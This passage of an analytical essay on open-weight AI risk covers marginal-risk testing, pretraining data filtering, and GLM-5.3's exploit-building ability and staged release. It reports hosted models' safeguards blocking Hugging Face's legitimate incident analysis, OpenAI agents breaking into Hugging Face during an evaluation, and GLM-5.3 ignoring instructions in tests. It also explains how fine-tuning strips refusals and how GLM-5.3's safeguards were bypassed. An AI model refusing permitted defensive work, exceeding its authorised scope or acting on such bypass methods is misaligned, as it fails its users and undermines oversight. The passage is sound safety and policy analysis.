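Every release passes the test, yet together they add 21 points and cross the limit. The seventh developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more capable than one people can already download. If the developers had measured from the original 40 and allowed a total increase of 10, they would have stopped before the fourth release. Measurement error makes the problem worse, because a test that is uncertain by several points may not detect a 3-point increase.

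Wallace and colleagues warn that their own method could allow a series of releases to push open-weight models to High or beyond without any single large step. They urge developers to consider absolute risk as well.

The baseline for comparison shifted during OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. OpenAI at first compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Then Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI cited their strong biology results as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the capabilities available in open-weight models. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, the same model would have looked like a larger advance over what was already available.

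The baseline has risen considerably since then. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on OpenAI's easy simulated networks without help. By October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. The tests are different, so comparing them doesn't give a rate of progress, but a model that only matches today's best open-weight model could clearly do more damage than gpt-oss.

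### The reply: a model no better than its rivals changes little

There is a strong reply to the accumulation argument. An attacker will choose the best available model, so what matters is how much a release raises the maximum:

added ability = the new model's score − the best score already available, or zero if the new model is no better.

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 46 and a new one scores 45. The new model adds no danger by this measure, and neither would ten more like it. Withholding it would deprive researchers and businesses of a useful model while attackers kept using the better one. On this view, the danger comes entirely from releases that raise the highest score.

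I find this fairly convincing for Inkling. Several open-weight models were stronger on general tests, and Thinking Machines found no dangerous ability that would set Inkling apart. The company also argues that defenders already face models at least as capable as Inkling, so keeping one more private would help them little.

It fits gpt-oss less well. The model did significantly better than its open-weight rivals at finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, and Wallace and colleagues concede that the release may have added a small amount of biological risk. OpenAI also found that no single open-weight model led on every biology test. An attacker can use a different model for each part of a task, so a model that is no better overall can still help if it is the best at one difficult part.

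Test scores also don't measure how easily people can use a model. Wallace and colleagues treated scores as the only factor, but acknowledge that ease of fine-tuning or running a model could matter too. Because gpt-oss fits on a single graphics card, it may have added more risk than its scores suggest, while Inkling probably added less because it has demanding hardware requirements.

The reply also offers no guidance to the developer whose model raises the maximum, since that developer has no equally capable open-weight rival to cite. It can compare its model with hosted ones instead, but these have monitoring and account checks that published weights lack. Zhang notes that marginal-risk comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to agree on. A developer that can choose open-weight models, hosted models or web search as its baseline has a good chance of finding a comparison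 that makes its release look harmless.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would reserve the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring for open-weight releases that exceed the best hosted models. This concentrates effort on the releases that make the most difference, but the best hosted models keep improving. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed them by an average of four months since January 2026. Open-weight models could become dangerous without ever overtaking hosted ones.

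A developer therefore needs a fixed limit that others can see, as well as a comparison with rivals. OpenAI had a limit when it released gpt-oss but did not publish the thresholds. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High. They thought releasing weights safely would then require new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks, as well as stronger defences in society against biological and cyber attacks.

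## Deep Ignorance: filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

Worst-case testing can show a developer that an open-weight model is too dangerous to publish, but it does not make the model safer. Data filtering is meant to make the model safer by leaving no hidden dangerous knowledge for users to recover.

The more common approach is to train on nearly everything and deal with the dangerous parts afterwards. Developers can use refusal training or the more ambitious method of "unlearning", which is meant to erase particular knowledge from a finished model. Neither lasts long once people have the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) cites many studies in which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, undid such safeguards. A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of text.

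### An earlier attempt at tamper resistance

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make such safeguards last. Their method simulates tampering during training and adjusts the weights so that the tampering fails. They used it to restrict weapons-related knowledge and to protect refusals, and reported that it was the first method to withstand the attacks they tried.

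Qi and colleagues in 2024 and Che and colleagues in 2025 re-evaluated the method with their own attacks and, according to O'Brien and colleagues, found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning. It also left models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. The original claim covered only the attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues had considered, and a defence trained against simulated attacks can fail against others.

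### Building the filter

O'Brien and colleagues, from AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, tried prevention instead. They trained several language models from scratch on different versions of the same data, then measured what each had learned about biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). The final phase of training, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, used more instructional and specialised material.

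The filter has two stages:

1. **A keyword search.** The team used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to extract a list of terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data, as about 92% of the pretraining documents did.
2. **A classifier.** A small language model, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and estimates how likely each is to contain unwanted material. The filter removes those above a set threshold.

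Because the classifier ran on so few documents, it used only 0.83% as much computation as training the model. All of the filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors.

For both of the main filtered models, the pretraining filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the keyword search flagged, 8.42% of the total. The models differed only in the final phase of training, where the "strong" filter again used keywords alone and removed 9.36% of documents, while the "weak" filter added the classifier and removed 4.96%. The classifier therefore cleared nearly half of the documents that the keywords had flagged, which suggests that filtering by keywords alone discards a lot of harmless science. The filtered models still trained on 550 billion tokens, so any drop in their performance was not simply due to having less text.

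### What the filtered models had learned

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The team had trained its models only until they passed 50%, so an ordinary score would have been a poor measure of what the models knew.

The team made two stricter versions of the test. One leaves out every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

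For comparison, the team applied "circuit breaking" to the unfiltered model. This method trains a finished model so that dangerous text, but not harmless text, scrambles its internal processing. A second version also trains the model to resist internal disturbances that would bring out the unwanted behaviour. The two versions performed about equally well overall.

| Test | Filtered models | Unfiltered model with circuit breaking |
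|---|---|---|
| Biothreat questions, options shown | Less knowledge than the unfiltered model | Slightly less than the filtered models |
| Biothreat questions, options not shown together | About the same as guessing | Slightly more than the filtered models |
| After fine-tuning on harmless text | No change | The safeguard quickly fails |
| After fine-tuning on biothreat-related text | Still well below the unfiltered model | The safeguard fails far sooner |
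| Answer supplied in the prompt | No protection | Resists using it |

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss. Their models were weaker than other open-weight models of a similar size, so the experiment could not show how filtering would affect a leading model's performance.

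### Putting the knowledge back

The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biothreat-related scientific text, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards applied after pretraining. Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts" (University of Oxford, 2025).

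That overstates the result, because the filtered models did gain some knowledge from the fine-tuning, and more training would probably have taught them more. The 305 million fine-tuning tokens were less than 0.06% of the original training text, and each run took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much training, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

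"Deep Ignorance" suggests that finding suitable text would be the harder part for an attacker. The WMDP datasets and tests, a harmless substitute for truly dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to prepare, and the real material should be harder to assemble. That difficulty might stop an individual, but probably not the well-funded attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, and others could then download that attacker's modified model.

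Filtering also leaves the developer with a collection of the removed documents, which is roughly what an attacker would want. O'Brien and colleagues did not publish theirs.

### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

The best evidence comes from fine-tuning the models on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to biology. Models with circuit breaking quickly began answering biothreat questions again, while the filtered models did not improve. The new text did not contain the answers, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights of the models with circuit breaking.

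This fits an explanation that Jain and colleagues proposed in 2023. They found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them. Further training can remove the wrapper with few examples because it does not have to teach the model anything new. When the developer has filtered the facts out of the training data, an attacker has to supply them and train the model until it learns them. Researchers still know little about how the two kinds of ignorance differ inside a model.

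A company can also disable circuit breaking by accident when it fine-tunes a model on its own records, but it is unlikely to teach the model about biological weapons that way.

The same reasoning may explain why filtering toxic text works less well. To help with a biological weapon, a model needs precise facts, which O'Brien and colleagues suspect come from a small share of documents. Rudeness and a willingness to go along with harmful requests don't depend on such facts, so a model can pick them up from almost anywhere.

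The team also added false information about biological threats to the training data. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the made-up documents familiarised the models with biology in general, which helped them guess.

### Information from outside the model

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it when someone provides it. Deep Ignorance tested this with 1,000 questions written from biology papers, asked with and without a passage containing the answer. Filtered models did well when they had the passage. Adding circuit breaking made them much less able to use the passage, so the two methods work better together than either does alone. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

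In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues thought that giving a model search tools would add little danger, because anyone who can search for the information can also read it. O'Brien, the lead author, has since changed his mind. In a LessWrong post, he explains that he knows how to program but still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock (O'Brien, 2026). Similarly, a person with all the relevant papers could benefit from a model that reads them, plans the work and solves problems along the way.

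O'Brien now says filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models and worries that his paper painted "a too rosy picture". He thinks a robust solution would stop a model both from learning dangerous material and from reasoning about it when someone supplies it. In his view, nobody yet knows how to do this, and spending more on existing techniques will not be enough.

A model might also work out what the filter removed. When O'Brien announced the paper, a commenter argued that a model with good general physics and chemistry could reconstruct dangerous knowledge from first principles, and that a developer could prevent this only by removing the general science or the reasoning ability that makes the model useful. The experiment provides little evidence about this, because its models were small and not trained to reason at length. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time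 but to stop working as models improve.

This objection is probably weaker in biology than in mathematics or programming. Many biological facts come from experiments, and a model cannot work out the result of an experiment by reasoning alone. Still, Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from filtered data, since language models are surprisingly good at combining scattered pieces of information.

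### Anthropic's version

In August 2025, the same month as *Deep Ignorance*, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data with the same number of examples.

The filtered model scored 30.8% on harmful-knowledge questions, against 33.7% for the unfiltered one. Random guessing scores 25%, so the fair comparison is between the points each model gained above that:

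(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

Anthropic's filter removed about a third of the measurable knowledge, with no significant loss on general knowledge, code, prose, mathematics or ordinary science. This effect is much weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*, which reported near-chance results, though the two teams used different models and tests. Anthropic also set its threshold to protect useful abilities, while O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much data.

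Choosing a classifier was hard. Chen and colleagues compared several methods on artificial documents, and a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, performed best when given instructions on what to flag. It was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model. When they added Claude as a second check, the filtered model's harmful-knowledge score rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. A developer could therefore choose a filter that performs well in tests and learn only after an expensive training run that it does not work.

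Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge. This omission matters less for Anthropic's own products than it would for an open-weight release, because Anthropic offers Claude as a hosted model.

### Larger models and finer filters

Training models from scratch is expensive, so most public experiments use small ones, and their results may not apply to models hundreds of times larger. Casper and colleagues point out that large models may learn more from each example, so the few documents that a filter misses could matter more. Filters also have to work in many languages.

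Filtering had an encouraging result in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse on viral proteins but not on others, and the effect was greater for larger models. The same may not hold for ordinary language models, because protein databases usually record which organism a sequence came from, while web pages don't label dangerous paragraphs.

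That problem led to finer filters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted text often appears in otherwise harmless documents. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep the unwanted passage or discard the harmless text around it. Filtering token by token lets the developer exclude only the unwanted passage.

### Suppression and removable parts

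*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression during pretraining, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Normal training adjusts a model's weights to make it better at predicting text. Between rounds of normal training on filtered data, Glarou and Jaggi adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

Adding suppression to filtering made the missing knowledge much harder to restore. Fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. An attacker could find it difficult to collect that much more text on a narrow subject. But a 1-billion-parameter model is small, and the method doesn't prevent a model from using information in a prompt.

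Another approach lets the model learn the dangerous material but confines that knowledge to a part the developer can remove. In gradient routing, a method from 2024, the developer labels some of the training data as dangerous and allows it to change only certain weights. Before release, the developer deletes those weights and publishes the rest. The developer could keep the complete model for approved users, such as vaccine researchers, without training a second one.

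The method depends on the dangerous knowledge staying in the weights where the developer puts it. If some of it spreads to other weights, the published model will still contain it. Early experiments used small models, so it is too soon to say whether the method would work for a large open-weight release.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler form of separation for hosted models. The provider could filter the model's training data and keep sensitive information in a separate database, which the model could access only when serving trusted users. This takes advantage of the filtered model's ability to use information supplied to it. It would not stop someone with an open-weight model from connecting it to their own database.

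### Which developers filter

Most leading AI companies do some basic filtering for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned such filtering, but none had given precise details of what and how much it removed, or how well it worked.

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, according to the model card quoted in Fortune (2025). Yet the version altered for worst-case testing still beat human experts on written questions about biological threats. Casper and colleagues describe the filtering as ineffective and suspect that success depends on the details of how a developer filters. OpenAI has not published enough of those details for outsiders to tell what went wrong.

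Moonshot AI tried to curb hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large model released in October 2026. AISI had no uncurbed version for comparison, but Moonshot had tested one itself. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the released model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while the uncurbed version scored 90.5%. The measures doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still outperformed Kimi K3.

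Besides filtering the training data, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the simulated tasks on which the model practises. This matters because a model can learn to hack by trial and error as well as by reading. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training. Unless Moonshot also filtered K3's original data, K3.1 Pro started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking. The comparison would then show the effect of leaving hacking out of later training, which is a weaker safeguard than leaving it out from the start.

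Even thorough filtering would have trouble removing hacking skills, because hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Programmers must find security flaws to fix them, and attackers must find them to exploit them. Moonshot kept K3.1 Pro's general coding skills, and the model scored 65.7% on a demanding test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A model that can read unfamiliar code, run programs and learn from errors already has many of the skills hacking requires. A filter might work better if it focused on the additional steps needed to turn a flaw into a working attack.

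Tencent also limited its Hy4 model's cybersecurity training to defensive content, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026).

O'Brien worries that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution. He considers Moonshot's results fairly weak, and says one could plausibly accuse the company of "safetywashing", or making a modest measure sound like a strong safeguard. That may be too harsh, since Moonshot published the comparison that reveals the weakness. Most developers have not published such a comparison. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that AI companies keep their pretraining methods secret because of competition and copyright concerns.

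## GLM-5.3: weights held back for two weeks

Moonshot and Tencent limited how much their models learned about hacking. Z.ai instead trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, then held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened the safeguards.

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, in Beijing in 2019. In January 2026 the company became the first major Chinese AI developer to sell shares to the public, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights on 28 August. In their Reuters report on the announcement, Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, later wrote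 a safety framework with Z.ai.

### Better at building attacks

Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Yet in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai called the model's cyber ability "emergent", which suggests that nobody planned it, and wrote that it "developed faster than we expected" as the company expanded post-training. The company had worked to improve this ability, though the speed of the improvement may have surprised it. It could have done less of this training, as Moonshot chose to do two months later.

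GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai had published in June, so all its gains over GLM-5.2 came from post-training. Z.ai had in effect shown how much more dangerous a developer with enough skill and computing power could make a public model within two months. Testing GLM-5.2 as released would not have revealed this.

The table gives Z.ai's results alongside those for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. An exploit is code that turns a flaw into a working attack.

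| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (1,507 tasks) | Identify flaws in real software and confirm them | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (41 tasks) | Develop exploits for real flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (869 tasks), two hours each | Build working attacks | 29 tasks | 105 tasks | 181 tasks |
| ExploitGym, six hours each | Build working attacks | 39 tasks | 130 tasks | 247 tasks |

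GLM-5.3 improved most at the later stages of an attack. On CyberGym, it scored slightly above the 83.3% of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model. On ExploitGym, it completed 130 tasks in six hours, while the open-weight Kimi K3 completed 70. The release therefore added little to the ability of open-weight models to confirm flaws, but considerably improved their ability to exploit them. The ExploitGym comparison is somewhat imprecise because each result comes from a single run and Z.ai adjusted the time limits for each model's text generation speed.

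A high score also doesn't show that a model can find unknown flaws by itself. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis on an Italian website, notes that CyberGym and ExploitGym don't measure that ability. In CyberGym's own paper, people checked 759 crashes that models had triggered in software and confirmed only nine new flaws, or about one in 84.

### What the partners found

Z.ai did have evidence from real software. According to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026), it had worked with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security teams including Qi An Xin, Venustech, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab and DarkNavy. Together they reported 2,436 flaws in 269 projects after experts reviewed the findings. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and others were in Android, Windows and macOS.

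Antipov (2026) notes in *Китайская GLM-5.3 против Claude Mythos 5* that the count covers Z.ai's GLM family of models, not just GLM-5.3, and puts the number of critical flaws at 107. Axios reports more than 1,000 critical and high-severity flaws, while SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports 1,097 of medium to high severity. The oldest flaw dated from 1981, and the flaws had gone unnoticed for an average of 26.6 years.

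Z.ai set up a public ledger of the flaws, which listed 53 as disclosed and 2,383 as under embargo when the company announced the model, according to news.baeke.info (2026). An embargo gives the software's makers time to prepare a fix before attackers learn of a flaw. That protection would last only until somebody else found the same flaw, and from 28 August anyone with enough hardware could use the same model to look for it.

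### Two weeks of controlled access

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages over a short period, first running the model on its own servers and then offering the same model for public download. Between the announcement and the public release, selected security partners worked with it in controlled environments, and paying customers could use it through the company's GLM Coding Plan, according to SiliconANGLE. Z.ai said it would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users in a "trusted access" programme.

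Baptista and Chen list three protections that Z.ai said it had added:

- systems that screen risky requests
- monitoring of what the model does as it works
- refusal training against malicious tasks

Z.ai designed the safeguards to let through legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching security and authorised testing. Such work is difficult to identify from the text of a request, because defenders routinely build exploits to prove that a flaw is real, and an attacker would ask the model for the same thing. Knowing who the user is helps, which is the main argument for trusted access.

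The company also started two programmes for defenders. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities. Open Source Shield offers audits and model access to selected open-source projects, whose volunteer maintainers often have no security budget.

### What came with the weights

The refusal training was the only one of the three protections that was part of the weights. Anyone running their own copy could leave out the screening and monitoring. Trusted access also lost much of its purpose, because people Z.ai had declined to verify could now download the model. Z.ai acknowledged on the day of the announcement that it would be unable to control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

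The licence also did not restrict harmful use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an analysis from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai chose the MIT License, which lets people use, change and sell the software with almost no conditions. Unlike Meta's Llama licences, it has no acceptable-use policy for Z.ai to enforce. The analysis contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

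By 6 September, nine days after the release, Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads of the model, 37 compressed copies and three fine-tuned versions. One user or automated system may download the files many times, so the download count does not show how many people have the model. Its 753 billion parameters would fill about 753 gigabytes if stored at one byte each, so most people would need to rent hardware or pay a company that hosts the model. Hosting companies could still screen requests, but the licence does not require them to.

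By the end of September, versions with the protections removed were circulating online, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), an AI-written French summary of a report in The Decoder.

### Two assessments in September

CAISI, part of NIST, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and found that it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Its July assessment of GLM-5.2 shows how the agency compares models. For that report, CAISI ran its own evaluations, considered the developer's published results and placed American and Chinese models on a common scale. It used item response theory, a method from exam design, to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. This allows a fairer comparison than a simple average, which counts easy and hard tasks equally.

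On CAISI's general capability scale, a model rated 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the lower-rated model has an even chance, the higher-rated one has odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance.

In the July assessment, CAISI also tested safeguards and found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than other Chinese open-weight models against attempts to bypass its refusals or hijack it during a task. But NIST (2026) cautioned that people who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards.

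*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), Anthropic's assessment published on 29 September, compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that Anthropic had announced in April. GLM-5.3 built an exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). If each model made 410 independent attempts, two equally able models would differ by at least this much about half the time, so the test gives little reason to think Mythos Preview was better at this task. It does not prove that they were equal either, and a low overall success rate can hide large differences on particular targets.

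Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated attacks. Simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the test. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 had "lax safeguards" that significantly increased what malicious users could do, though they acknowledged that defenders could also benefit from the model.

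These figures suggest that Z.ai's refusal training was weak even against people who would not know how to modify a model, who are the people refusals are most useful against. The comparison with Claude is less informative because Anthropic hosts its models and can add safeguards that users cannot access.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publicise the result, since it would gain if customers or governments came to see cheap Chinese models as dangerous. It sells hosted models that compete with Z.ai's, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of its leading American rivals. A month after the assessment, Anthropic filed to go public.

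This is a reason to look for confirmation, and there is plenty for the model's abilities. CAISI had reached its finding 12 days earlier, though it too belongs to a government that competes with China in AI. The security firm Irregular reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which would be a problem for attackers and defenders alike. Japan's AI Safety Institute found on 30 October that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). The claim about safeguards has less support from others,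 and only Anthropic has reported the exact range of 64% to 100%.

### Attacks built from published fixes

Epoch AI studied a more practical problem, the patch gap. An open-source project usually publishes a fix in its code before the update reaches users. In that interval, an attacker can study the fix, identify the flaw and attack people still running the old version. This used to take scarce expertise and a lot of time.

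In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the public changes Mozilla had made to its Firefox browser since the version people were using. With about $1,000 of computing, the model built an attack that could read files on a user's computer and steal saved passwords when the user merely visited a web page. It did this for all six Firefox releases Epoch tested between 17 September and 26 October.

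The model took between 12 and 48 hours to develop each attack, according to the Russian news report *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026). With six releases in under six weeks, or about one a week, an attacker who started as soon as the fixes appeared could often have had several days to use the attack. Each attack also required a flaw that nobody had made public, which the model rediscovered every time, to escape the browser's protective isolation. Epoch reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October.

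Epoch spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Google's Chrome and failed. Le Fil IA reports that in Anthropic's tests a lighter version of the model, GLM-5.3 Flash, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. The two tests must have set very different tasks, and Epoch's is the better guide to whether an attacker could reach people whose browser is up to date. Epoch's failure also shows that well-defended software can still withstand GLM-5.3, though a stronger model may succeed.

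### How much damage so far?

These tests don't measure what people have done with the model. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, addressed that question in an October essay, "The cyber risk discourse is broken". Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview, and saw little public evidence that much had changed even though its weights had been public for over a month. Lambert concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". In Lambert's view, there would have been more security incidents, but the effect would have been more like an acceleration than a sudden jump in risk.

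Lambert was responding to strong predictions. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster", and Anthropic had warned that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe".

Within weeks, a run of serious vulnerability disclosures became known as "Black October". They included flaws in the programming language PHP and in GitLab, a service where companies store code. In a follow-up, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it". Lambert thought "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software. Lambert also pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use Epoch's exploit, for instance, a criminal would still have to set up a malicious website and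 get Firefox users to visit it.

Black October is weak evidence against open weights in particular. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that researchers found the PHP flaws in audits using hosted models from OpenAI and Google. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in the weekly newsletter *AI #192* on 29 October that there had been no major damage because most of the important hacks so far had come from researchers and authorised testers. He expected that to change.

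Axios reported that the security firm Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government before GLM-5.3's weights were released. This does not show that GLM-5.3 has made such attacks more common.

Lambert is right that a prediction of disaster should count as wrong if no disaster comes, but a month or two is too short to tell. Victims often discover a break-in long after it happened, and neither they nor the police can usually tell which model an attacker used. Low reported damage could therefore mean that the release was harmless, or that nobody has yet discovered the harm or traced it to the model, though it counts against the most dramatic forecasts.

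### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

The best evidence that open-weight models help defenders comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into its systems during a security evaluation. When Hugging Face tried to investigate using leading American models, their safeguards blocked the work, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Analysing an attack can look much like preparing one. A defender may not have time to apply for special access during an emergency, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that the defender already has.

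This was one case, and it involved a company with unusual expertise and an earlier, weaker model. Trusted access to a hosted model could have met the same need if Hugging Face had arranged it in advance. Such access would not help a small organisation that no provider has heard of, a point Z.ai made when it argued that advanced defensive tools should not belong to a few closed providers.

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), security researcher Joshua Saxe argues more broadly that AI favours defenders. They outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before anyone else sees it. In Saxe's view, AI gives skilled attackers less that is new because they can already get into almost any organisation, while defenders are losing and have every reason to adopt it quickly. Saxe adds that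 AI able to write convincing scams has been available for years without transforming crime.

Yet Saxe is also among those most worried about open weights. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes criminals managing teams of hacking agents through each stage of an intrusion, on private hardware where nobody can monitor them. Both positions can be true, because wide access helps whichever side uses it faster. Saxe wants hosted models to be widely available and monitored, which gives defenders the best tools, while attackers tend to avoid monitored services. Saxe also wants American companies to release more open-weight models, partly because abandoning that market would also be risky.

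Some defenders fix flaws much more slowly than others. Mozilla can ship a fix to Firefox users within days. But owners of networked cameras, door controls and building systems often do not know what equipment they have and rarely patch it, according to an expert quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert*. A flaw that AI finds in this equipment today may stay open for years. Defenders' numbers and computing power help little here, because someone still has to install the fix.

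Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it is no longer possible to keep such abilities from attackers. Uren was writing in June about a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On this view, the only useful policy is faster defence. The view is probably right about the long run, since open-weight models keep catching up with hosted ones. It is less convincing as an argument against delay, because an organisation that needs six months to secure its systems is better off if attackers get a stronger model in six months rather than now.

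So far, whether open weights help or harm seems to depend more on the target than on the model. They look helpful for organisations with security staff and self-updating software, but harmful for everyone who depends on old, unmaintained equipment, and those people have no say in the release.

### What two weeks could achieve

After a model finds a flaw, someone has to confirm it, report it, write and test a repair, and publish an update, and then users have to install it. Security researchers commonly give software makers about 90 days before publishing a flaw, and users can take much longer to install the update.

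Fourteen days is very little time by comparison. To fix all 2,436 flaws between the announcement and the release, developers would have had to fix 174 a day. The flaws were spread over 269 projects, about nine in each, but many open-source projects have only a few volunteers. The partners had a longer head start than the public delay suggests, because they had found these flaws before 14 August, but the ledger listed only 2% of them as disclosed when the two weeks began.

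Anthropic's experience suggests that more time would have been of limited help. It gave defenders access to Mythos Preview from 7 April through a restricted programme, Project Glasswing, 143 days before Z.ai published a model of similar ability. Fasano and colleagues report that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), in November the security firm VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, with another 4,866 reported to maintainers. Finding flaws has clearly become much faster than fixing them, although the ledger may not yet show every repair.

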